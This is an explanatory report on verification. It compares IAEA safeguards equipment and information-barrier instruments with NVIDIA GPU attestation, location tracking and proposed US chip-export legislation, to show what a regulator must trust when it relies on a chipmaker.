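JNFL is building a second plant, J-MOX, on the same site. It will turn the mixed plutonium and uranium oxide powder from the reprocessing plant into up to 130 tonnes of fuel a year for Japanese reactors. Chew and colleagues describe plans for more than 20 unattended systems to measure nuclear material and more than 50 cameras, all sending data to a central server. The IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and JNFL will each own and maintain some of the equipment.

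For J-MOX, the partners set up a joint technical committee in early 2006, more than four years before construction began. It includes the IAEA, the Japanese authorities and JNFL. For each shared system, the committee reviews the requirements, design, test plans, test results and maintenance plans, and work moves to the next stage only with its approval. This should let the IAEA object before a system is built, whereas at Rokkasho the partners often discovered only afterward that a system lacked authentication.

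JNFL has also given the IAEA virtual tours of parts of the plant that are not yet built, so that the two can agree where equipment should go. Such a tour could reveal a long, exposed cable route in time to avoid another conduit retrofit. In January 2024 a Japanese specialist who had worked on J-MOX at JNFL joined the IAEA's team, where he helps review technical documents and explain them to his colleagues.

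The equipment will also be less experimental. Several of the planned instruments have predecessors in use at an older Japanese plutonium fuel plant, and the IAEA has improved their designs based on inspectors' experience there. The partners are standardising components and data software, which makes the systems cheaper to install and maintain. But, as with identical seals, a flaw in a standard component could affect many systems at once.

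The IAEA first drafted its safeguards approach for J-MOX in 2006 and was still revising it about 18 years later, when Chew and colleagues wrote. The approach determines which equipment the plant needs, so although the committee was set up early, further changes could still affect designs it has already approved.

### Where to split the glove-box signal

At J-MOX, the IAEA has to split and authenticate the signals from JNFL's glove-box monitor, the Glove Box Unattended Assay and Monitoring system (GUAM). A similar system at Rokkasho has 142 neutron detectors and 30 hubs, each of which takes signals from up to eight detectors. The hubs send the data over an optical fibre loop to a computer that timestamps it and calculates count rates. A second computer uses those rates to calculate how much plutonium and uranium is in each glove box.

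If the IAEA took its copy from the second computer, it would have only one connection to protect, but it would have to trust everything JNFL's equipment had done to the data before that point. If it took a copy at each hub, it could do the calculations itself, but it would need 30 protected connections and would still have to trust the cables between the detectors and the hubs. Taking a copy from each detector would leave the least room for interference but require 142 connections, each with an enclosure for inspectors to examine.

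JNFL has contracted Los Alamos, the US laboratory, to develop GUAM. The IAEA has asked the US government's support programme to let it work with Los Alamos on a joint-use method that would cut costs while the IAEA keeps control of how the detectors are authenticated. Involving the developers makes sense because they know the system best and can still change it. But they would then be helping to design both the operator's instrument and the protections against its misuse, which would make the IAEA's practice of taking vulnerability reviewers from a different member state's support programme particularly valuable.

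Even if the split were secure, the neutron counts could still be wrong. Technicians at Rokkasho calibrated the glove-box monitor by introducing known amounts of plutonium, and inspectors at J-MOX would need a similar test that they controlled themselves.

### Both plants in 2026

Neither plant is operating commercially. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reported in May that JNFL had postponed completion of the reprocessing plant 27 times. The current deadline is the end of March 2027. The governor of Aomori, the plant's prefecture, said the deadline would definitely slip again, while the national government maintained that it had not changed. In September the plant was still unfinished, according to a Japan Times article carried in nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

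Under JNFL's provisional plan of January 2026, the Rokkasho plant would reprocess its first 70 tonnes of fuel between October 2027 and March 2028. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) adds that reprocessing should reach 400 tonnes a year, half the design capacity, in the fiscal year that begins in April 2030. JNFL expects J-MOX to produce its first fuel that year. World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (2024) gives the official target for completing J-MOX as the fiscal year ending in March 2028.

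Rokkasho is therefore good evidence of what shared equipment costs to install, but much weaker evidence of how well it works over time. Inspectors have used the equipment during commissioning and tests, not through years of production at 800 tonnes a year. Any original instruments still in place would be about twenty years old by the time commercial reprocessing began.

No public account from 2026 appears to describe the safeguards equipment at either plant. The most recent account, by Chew and colleagues, dates from about 2024. At that time Japan's nuclear regulator did not allow any equipment, including the IAEA's, to be installed at J-MOX until it had finished its safety reviews. The IAEA had based its original budget on the plant opening in 2012, and it expected that further delays would require more money for staff and for replacing outdated hardware and software.

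The cameras are a minor worry because the IAEA can use them elsewhere and buy more later. Specialised detectors are harder to redeploy. Chew and colleagues expect JNFL to provide suitable storage for equipment that arrives before the building is ready, because they are concerned that poor conditions could damage it. The IAEA will also need to protect the equipment against tampering, since the operator could store it for years before inspectors take their first measurement.

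## Instruments built by the inspected country in arms control

However the IAEA splits the signal at J-MOX, its inspectors will be able to read the neutron counts. A country that opens its weapons plutonium to inspection is unlikely to allow that, because the counts and the mix of isotopes could reveal something about how its weapons work. The inspected country, or host, may therefore insist on building the instrument itself and hiding the readings from the inspectors.

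Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, launched in 1996. According to the IAEA (2001), the aim was a system for verifying weapon-origin material that the two countries had released from their defence programmes. The United States was also helping Russia build a store at Mayak, in the Urals, for up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) explain in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* that Russia was to build the measuring equipment there, so that US inspectors would not learn classified details of the plutonium.

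### A measurement behind a barrier

An information barrier lets an instrument measure a secret object in full but show the inspector only whether it passed. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the AVNG, the instrument that experts from the three parties specified. It would check whether a sealed container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons material, and whether the plutonium's mass is above an agreed threshold.

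The third answer needs two detectors. Most of the neutrons come from plutonium-240, so a neutron counter can estimate how much of that isotope is present. A gamma-ray detector measures that isotope's share of the plutonium. If a container holds 231 g of plutonium-240 and that is 6.6 per cent of the plutonium, the total plutonium mass is 231 / 0.066 = 3,500 g. If the threshold is 2 kg, a green light comes on, and the inspector learns only that the mass exceeds it.

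Shielded cabinets keep signals from getting in or out. The computers have no hard drives and hold classified data only in memory that goes blank without power. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power.

The AVNG also has an open mode, in which inspectors can see the full data from unclassified plutonium. This is a useful test only if the instrument works the same way in secure mode. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how the designers tried to ensure this. One computer controls the mode and another does the measuring, and data can pass only from the measuring computer to the control computer. The measuring computer therefore receives no signal that would let it treat secret items differently.

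### Authentication against certification

Inspectors need authentication in the broad sense, meaning assurance that a green light reflects what is in the container. The host needs certification, meaning assurance that the instrument will not leak secrets or create a safety hazard. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) observe in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that a barrier protecting the host's secrets also blocks information that inspectors could use to confirm the host's declaration.

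These instruments are also difficult to repair. US laboratories built two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000, the second outside the Trilateral Initiative. Langner and colleagues report that intermittent faults appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, and that engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because secure mode gave them no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggest letting the host read error codes privately through a one-way link. That would speed up repairs, but inspectors would have to accept the host's account of what had gone wrong.

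The length of a measurement can also reveal information, because a short counting time would suggest a stronger source (Tolk, 2007, *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*).

Each side also wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private, because inspectors who went last could add a hidden transmitter and a host that went last could change how the instrument behaves. Under New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored the equipment in its own building between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes certification as a prime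 opportunity for the host to tamper.

*AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) assumes that the host will supply the equipment even if both sides design it, because the host's nuclear sites have their own safety and security rules. Inspectors then have to authenticate a device made by the party with the most reason to alter it. Geelhood and colleagues point out that if inspectors can't do this, trusting the host's declaration about the plutonium would be cheaper than trusting its declaration about the instrument.

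Inspectors and the inspected country agree on much of the design. MacArthur and colleagues find that simple, modular and fully documented equipment helps with both authentication and certification, and that neither side should accept a component it does not understand.

### Looking for a hidden switch

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory led the US work on authenticating the Mayak equipment. Its staff worried most about a "hidden switch" that the host could trigger with a signal after the instrument had passed its tests. This is a version of Hatcher and colleagues' "button under the table".

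Geelhood and colleagues wanted designers to remove as many possible triggers and hiding places as they could. An unused computer port could carry a signal, so its lines should be grounded. An operator could send a message by holding down a button for a particular length of time, so a circuit should convert every press into the same signal for the computer. Circuit boards should preferably have only two layers, so that inspectors can see and photograph the connections. In *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, Kouzes and Fuller (2001) were willing to accept an older, lower-performance processor if it had fewer unnecessary features.

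Inspectors need to review the instrument's complete source code, which must contain any hidden function, because a designer who hid one is unlikely to mention it in the manual. To confirm that the instrument runs the code they have read, they compile it themselves with the same tools the host used and require the result to match the installed program exactly. The compiler could also be corrupt, so Tolk recommends buying it anonymously, which makes it hard for an adversary to tamper with the inspectors' copy.

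Inspectors can recheck the program before each use. They choose a number, the instrument hashes it together with the stored program, and they compare the result with one from a trusted copy. The host cannot prepare the answer in advance because it does not know the number. But altered software could keep a clean copy of the program in spare memory and hash that instead, which is one reason to eliminate unused memory, as Geelhood and colleagues advise.

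Establishing what a chip does is harder. Geelhood and colleagues warn that the host could obtain two custom chips that look identical but work differently, and swap one for the other. They prefer chips whose programming inspectors can read out and compare.

Inspectors can also use reference standards, but Langner and colleagues caution that unclassified samples may be quite unlike the secret items. MacArthur and colleagues doubt that anyone could put a blind standard into the host's instrument without the host knowing which standard it was, so blind standards look impractical. An electronic pulse generator could imitate many samples, but it would test only the equipment after the detectors.

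These reviews take time and money. In *Authentication Procedures*, Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) expect the cost to rise faster than the confidence gained, and they expect confidence never to reach 100 per cent.

### Choosing among identical units

Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool inspectors have. MacArthur and colleagues use it to settle who examines the instrument last. The two sides design the instrument together, and the host certifies several copies. The inspectors pick one copy for the measurement and at least one more to take home, and both sides seal the rest as spares. Both sides then test the chosen instrument together and use it.

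The host has certified every copy of the instrument, so it can accept whichever one the inspectors choose. The inspectors can take their own copy apart without touching the one that will make the classified measurement. They have to choose before that measurement, because the host will not release a unit that has held classified data.

Suppose the host supplies ten units, and the inspectors choose one to use and two to examine. If the host has altered three, and the examination always reveals an alteration, the host succeeds only if the inspectors use an altered unit and examine two clean ones. The chance of that is 3/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 18 per cent. The chance that they examine at least one altered unit is 53 per cent. Altering more or fewer units would lower the host's odds, unless it altered all ten in a way the examination could not reveal.

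In that case, the inspectors would be certain to use an altered unit, and the two they took home would match it. Random selection reveals differences between units, so it would miss a feature hidden in all of them. The inspectors would have to recognise the feature or notice that the units departed from the agreed design. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that selection does not authenticate anything by itself, because someone still has to validate the chosen copy. A regulator that picked AI chips at random would have the same problem, because a chipmaker builds the same circuits into every chip of a given model and usually keeps their design secret.

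Comparing the instrument with one from a different manufacturer, as Li and colleagues did with gamma-ray detectors, might help inspectors find hidden features. Two independent makers are unlikely to have hidden the same one.

Specialists disagree about how much a private examination can reveal. MacArthur and colleagues thought that inspectors could completely reverse-engineer the hardware and software given enough time and access, so making a unit small enough to take home mattered more than making it simple. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, argue that current techniques cannot rule out undeclared circuits among millions of transistors with features around 50 nanometres across. If they are right, inspectors could still find a changed program or an extra component on a board, but the host could hide a function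 inside the chips of every unit with little risk of detection.

Random selection also depends on both units staying unchanged after the inspectors choose. The host could replace the selected instrument overnight in its own building, so inspectors still need seals and surveillance. Large detectors are hard to ship home, and MacArthur and colleagues describe a neutron detector made of six separate slabs, so inspectors could take just one. Smaller parts are cheaper to duplicate but easier to lose track of.

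### The demonstration at Sarov

The Trilateral Initiative ended before its instrument existed. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, reports that new governments in Washington and Moscow declared the Initiative a success in 2002 and left implementation to agreements between each state and the IAEA. They never negotiated those agreements. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the Initiative's model agreement could still serve as a basis for verification.

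The United States and Russia continued work on the instrument. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States paid for the final system and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes how VNIIEF showed it to US observers over three days in June 2009.

The AVNG was in a secure area, and the observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site. They followed the tests by telephone each morning and watched the video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to wave at particular times and gave them unpredictable objects to show, such as an airline baggage tag. They also chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next.

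The lights were correct every time. For example, 3.5 kg of plutonium with an isotope ratio of 0.07 passed all three tests. The operators also measured 1 kg sources, which were below the 2 kg threshold, and an imitation source with no plutonium. The control computer recognized unclassified contents by grooves in the containers, so the operators filled in one groove to make the system treat a known source as secret. When they opened a door during a secure measurement, the system shut down. Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of a fourth plutonium source, which was at both thresholds with a mass of 2 kg and a ratio of 0.10, so the demonstration provides little evidence about borderline items.

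This is good evidence that two rival nuclear powers can design a working information barrier together, but weaker evidence that inspectors could catch a cheating host. VNIIEF built and operated the instrument, and another Russian institute measured the reference plutonium, although US specialists checked the analysis of the data. The baggage tag showed when the video was made, but not what was inside the cabinets. The operators also knew which source they were loading, so they could in principle have used a hidden switch to produce the right lights. Thron and colleagues mention random selection of components only as something the modular design would make easier, and acknowledge that authentication will generally not give absolute confidence.

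The project also took too long. Luke reports that the specialists met twice a year early on and held monthly calls, but that high turnover over the years caused delays.

### Simpler instruments and fewer secrets

In 2007 Norway and the United Kingdom began a joint project on verifying warhead dismantlement. They developed an information barrier together and practised inspections, including one in which Norway played the nuclear-armed host. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United Kingdom to help it acquire them, so the barrier also had to keep the British from revealing weapon design information to Norway. The United States launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in 2014, and more than 25 states now work through it to develop verification methods.

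Some researchers have tried to avoid recording the secret at all. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experimental test of a protocol that Glaser, Barak and Goldston had proposed. Suppose a genuine warhead should add 300 counts to a detector. The host secretly preloads the detector with 700, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the 300. The host prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on a reference warhead and which on the item under inspection. If the host has adjusted one set to make a fake look genuine, there is an even chance that the inspector will use that set on the reference warhead, where it would give the wrong total. The inspector still needs a trusted reference warhead, for example one the inspector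 has selected from a deployed missile.

Kowitt and colleagues instead made the electronics simple enough to inspect. Other researchers had proposed 1980s computers, whose chips have larger features and whose makers could hardly have planned for a future treaty. Kowitt's team removed digital computing from the measurement. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them handle the raw detector signal.

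The instrument sends a pulse of neutrons through the object. Slower neutrons arrive later, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so the number arriving in a short time window depends on how much of that isotope is in the way. The circuit counts neutrons only in windows both sides agreed on beforehand and discards the rest. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness hides the object's contribution. If the foil lets through 60 per cent of the neutrons in a window and the object 50 per cent, 30 per cent reach the detector. An inspector who does not know the foil's thickness cannot work out the 50 per cent, but a second genuine object behind the same foil should also give 30 per cent.

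In tests with two windows, plates of highly enriched uranium gave consistent counts, and plates of depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake, gave different ones. The tests did not use an actual weapon. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not yet addressed how to authenticate the detector, its power supply, the cables or the neutron generator.

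No treaty currently lets inspectors use these instruments on warheads. Earlier US-Russian agreements focused on missiles and bombers. On-site inspections under New START were suspended in April 2020, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(11) Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2023), and the treaty expired almost six years later.

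## What a regulator must trust in a chipmaker's attestation

The Trilateral Initiative's planners expected the inspected country to build the measuring instrument, whereas a company inspected for its AI chips usually buys it. A cloud company that has to account for its chips would rely on the chips to report their own identity and firmware, and the chipmaker decides how they do so. The chipmaker isn't neutral, since a regulator's findings could reduce its sales.

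*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a general architecture for such reports. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in 2023 as guidance, not as a standard. The table applies the architecture's main roles to a graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA. Most AI developers use GPUs, and NVIDIA is the largest supplier.

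| Role | Task | For an NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own identity and state | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's keys and its ability to produce sound evidence | NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Lists the values that correct firmware should produce | NVIDIA |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against those values and a policy | NVIDIA's cloud service or another organisation's software |
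| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator |

Birkholz and colleagues expect a manufacturer to typically be both endorser and reference value provider, so "endorser" here covers both of NVIDIA's roles. They also distinguish trust, a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. Attestation is supposed to inform that choice, but it helps only someone who has already decided to trust the endorser.

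### From the factory to the signed report

Suppose a regulator asks a cloud company to account for one GPU. The chip signs its reports with a private key, which it receives during manufacture and which should never leave it. The chipmaker designs the circuit that stores the key and decides how the factory sets it. If the chipmaker, a contractor or a thief kept a copy, an ordinary computer could sign reports that appear to come from the chip, and a regulator who saw only the reports could not detect the forgery.

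NVIDIA's terms for the research version of its attestation services list the "device unique identity key pair" among the data the company collects. The phrase probably means only the public key, because a verifier does not need the private one. The privacy notice in NVIDIA's documentation mentions only the device's unique identity and certificates. A regulator would still want a clear statement of who has ever held the private key.

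NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key. The verifier checks the certificate using NVIDIA's root key, which all such certificates depend on for their authority. NVIDIA runs the service that reports whether it has revoked a certificate, for example because a key has leaked. If NVIDIA is slow to revoke the certificate, whoever has the leaked key can keep using it.

A dishonest chipmaker could certify chips that do not exist. Suppose a cloud company bought 10,000 GPUs and secretly passed 500 of them to a banned buyer. If the chipmaker certified 500 invented chips, the company could still produce 10,000 valid reports, unless the regulator had its own record of the serial numbers. A verifier can store the keys of individual chips instead of relying on certificates, but as Birkholz and colleagues point out, someone first has to establish that those keys are right, either by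 asking the endorser (here, the chipmaker) or by analysing the device's security.

When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware by hashing the code. This normally happens in layers. Code in permanent memory measures the program that loads next, and that program measures the one after it. Each layer must measure the next before starting it, and must not be able to change its own measurement.

Nothing measures the first layer, so the verifier has only the endorser's assurance that it works properly. If NVIDIA had made a mistake there, altered firmware might run while the chip reported the hash of the approved version. The report would look the same if NVIDIA had introduced the flaw deliberately.

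The regulator also needs to know what each measurement covers. A user raised this question on NVIDIA's developer forum in a post titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* According to the post, attestation starts with a random number, called a nonce. The driver, which is software on the host computer, passes the attestation request to a processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements. The verifier then checks the certificate, the signature and the measurements.

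The chip signs the nonce together with the measurements, so a data centre cannot reuse an old report. But if the cloud company's own software chose the nonce, the regulator cannot tell when it did so.

The cloud company also controls the driver and the network. It cannot alter a signed report without invalidating the signature, but it can withhold the report or send the challenge to a chip in another building. A valid response shows that a particular key signed it recently, but not where the chip holding that key is.

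A GPU's attestation also depends on the rest of the server. According to Intel's documentation for Trust Authority, its verification service, the GPU's protected environment relies on the one in the central processor to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the secure channel between them. A regulator relying on the whole server therefore also has to trust the processor's maker, which has its own keys and reference values. In a server with several GPUs, one component may collect the others' evidence and report how the machine is put together. An error in that component could lead the regulator to miscount the chips.

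### The list of correct values and the verifier

A signed hash is of little use until someone compares it with the correct value. NVIDIA publishes the correct values in files called Reference Integrity Manifests, which it signs and hosts. The IETF's wiki shows entries for GPU drivers and firmware, network cards and switches. One entry is for version 535.104.05 of the driver for NVIDIA's GH100 chip.

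If the measurements match, the chip has reported the software that NVIDIA published under that name. The measurements would still match if that software contained a flaw or an undisclosed function. NVIDIA could also leave a legitimate version off the list by mistake, and honest operators running it would fail the check.

In the IETF's architecture, the verifier's owner decides which of the listed versions are acceptable. If researchers found a serious flaw in an old driver, the regulator would need to know whether chips that still used it were passing attestation.

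NVIDIA offers to check a GPU's evidence itself through the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), a cloud service that compares the evidence with reference values and returns a signed token containing the result. NVIDIA promotes NRAS as a way for customers to avoid running their own attestation systems, and calls it the most secure option in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. But if NRAS wrongly passed a chip, a regulator who had received only the token would have no original evidence to check the result against.

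NVIDIA's overview of these services describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that systems are authentic and unmodified. That is a fair description for a bank that rents GPUs, since the confirmation comes from someone other than the cloud company. It is much less accurate for a regulator who doubts NVIDIA, because NVIDIA supplies the certificate, the correct values and the verdict.

Using another organisation's verifier removes only some of this dependence. Intel's service can check GPU evidence with a local component instead of sending it to NVIDIA, but Intel says this component still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA's service. NVIDIA could no longer falsify the comparison, but it could still supply a bad certificate or reference value. In NVIDIA's setup guide for another verifier, Trustee, NRAS evaluates the GPU's evidence. A regulator using Trustee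 this way could mistake NVIDIA's decision for an independent check.

The standard check requires contacting NVIDIA, even with a local verifier, so a data centre with no internet connection can't complete it. NVIDIA collects the IP address and the GPU's unique identity when it provides the service. From these it could often work out whose chips someone was checking, and when, which would be awkward for a regulator investigating NVIDIA or one of its large customers.

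The IETF's architecture describes two ways for the result to reach the regulator. In one, the "passport model", the cloud company sends the evidence to the verifier, receives the result and shows it to the regulator. The company can store a result and present it later, so the regulator has to check its date.

In the "background-check model", the cloud company gives the evidence to the regulator, which forwards it to a verifier. This seems better suited to inspection because the regulator can choose the nonce, keep the original evidence and ask a second verifier to examine it. However, the second verifier would normally rely on the same certificates and reference values from NVIDIA.

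### What a valid report establishes

If everyone in the chain has done their job, a valid report is strong evidence that a genuine NVIDIA chip recently presented known firmware and settings. The settings include confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the owner of the computer. A regulator could use the report to detect a counterfeit chip or modified firmware. If chipmakers later added firmware that recorded how a chip was used, attestation could also help show that this firmware was running.

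Researchers have published weaknesses in confidential-computing hardware, and some attacks become possible when the attacker has the device. A valid attestation report is therefore weaker evidence when the inspected company holds the chip.

The attestation report does not show what the chip is being used for. A GPU training a large model could produce the same report as one answering customers' questions or one doing nothing. An operating system can also measure the application it starts, so a server could report the hash of a training program. But the regulator would need to know what that program did, and would need other evidence of the data and the amount of computing used in training.

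Reports also come only from chips that someone connects to the system. If a company declares 8,000 GPUs and all of them pass, the regulator learns nothing about another 2,000 in an undeclared building. It would need sales records or a physical search to find them. The IAEA has the same problem with nuclear material that a state leaves out of its declaration.

Locating a chip requires a separate measurement, such as timing its response to a challenge from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a response within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 km from the server. If a company in Singapore relayed the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds longer.

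Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method is imprecise if the chip takes an unpredictable time to sign, since every 5 milliseconds of uncertainty adds 500 km to the possible distance. The private key must also exist only in the chip, because someone with a copy could respond from a computer next to the timing server. If the chipmaker ran the timing servers, the regulator would have to trust it about the chip's location as well as its identity.

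### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, no US statute required AI chips to report their location, but Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to keep smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip had been illegally diverted.

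The bill does not necessarily require attestation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip as possible mechanisms. A "company attestation" here appears to mean a statement by a company, which would give the regulator no cryptographic evidence. Rehman says that the Commerce Department would choose among these options and that any one would be enough.

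Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A company that knew the date could move chips in or out before the auditors arrived. The quoted wording supports the objection, but it would also allow the Commerce Department to choose random dates.

The bill also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This gives chipmakers some influence over which techniques qualify, because they know most about what their chips can do. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could implement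 the measures.

Foster added that they had never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. If his account is right, the association was publicly doubting a technique that its most important member considered feasible. A regulator that had to rely on the industry to judge feasibility might require much less than the chips could already do.

### Chip controls in the defence bill

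The Chip Security Act is most likely to become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow 2026) reported on a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compares the two versions' provisions on Asia.

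*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that NVIDIA and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions. One of their targets was the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A sales ban threatens revenue more directly than a requirement to report location, so the companies' objections to the package were not only about tracking.

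On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding the chip measures to the annual defence bill for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his approval as the last one needed to attach three export-control bills, apparently including the Chip Security Act. Congressional leaders were expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law if they stayed in the final text.

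On 16 November the Commerce Department also used its existing powers to announce a rule on remote access, because Chinese companies could otherwise get around export restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. A location report would not expose this, because the chip could be where its owner said it was while a customer in China used it over the internet.

### NVIDIA's own tracking tool

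NVIDIA has developed its own location service. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported its launch in December 2025. NVIDIA now offers it as part of Fleet Intelligence, which also monitors GPU health and checks GPU integrity. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the service had become generally available for free.

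On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of the millions it has sold. The tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls (also reported in IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). NVIDIA said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

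The announcement was a change from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). NVIDIA also supported legislation to give the remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. It presented the Fleet Intelligence requirement as a way to help combat smuggling and said it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration on the problem.

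The tool gives the bureau evidence it might otherwise lack, but NVIDIA decides which customers must use it and could change that decision. It does not require US cloud companies to use the tool, for example. The records come from a system that NVIDIA designed and operates, and the site visits are NVIDIA's too, so an auditor who used the visits to confirm the records would be checking one NVIDIA source against another.

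On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, about the smuggling of its chips into China and its sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Scott asking in his opening statement whether American companies could be entrusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of endangering national security to increase profits. These were accusations, not findings, but a regulator could hardly settle them using only location records supplied by NVIDIA.

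### China's concerns about backdoors

Chinese officials distrust the same technology for a different reason. A chip that reports to an American company could give that company, or the US government, information about Chinese users. A hidden function might let someone disable the chip from abroad. According to the finance site Parameter, Beijing warned NVIDIA about adding security vulnerabilities to its products, and officials blocked Chinese technology companies from buying its hardware after national security reviews.

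According to Wccftech, NVIDIA says its location software has no "kill switch". That could be true, since software can read a chip's identity and location without being able to turn the chip off. But a Chinese buyer would have trouble confirming it from an attestation, which would show only that the firmware matched NVIDIA's published version. The buyer would still have to trust NVIDIA about what that firmware and the circuits beneath it could do.

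## Which safeguards controls carry over to AI chips

A regulator or Chinese buyer that doubts NVIDIA's word needs evidence that NVIDIA cannot shape. The IAEA has long gathered such evidence about instruments it does not control. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools for use on AI. Krawec gave a high rating to a public database of company announcements, shipping data and other open sources, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Krawec gave a low rating to a complete list of the hardware in each data centre, because no central body has the power to demand one. That list would be the nearest equivalent of a nuclear operator's declaration. Many of the IAEA's other controls would be of little use without it, so a government would probably have to make it compulsory first.

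### Published plans for verifying AI agreements

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early plan for enforcing rules on large training runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The company training the model would keep enough records to prove to inspectors which training run had produced the snapshots. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. Like nuclear accounting, the plan combines a declaration, a check on that declaration and a search for anything undeclared. But the snapshots would come from the chip's own firmware, so the regulator would still depend on the chipmaker.

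*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways for states to check each other's large-scale computing. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices that outsiders attach, either taps on network cables or sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress, but that the methods relying on people need much less preparation.

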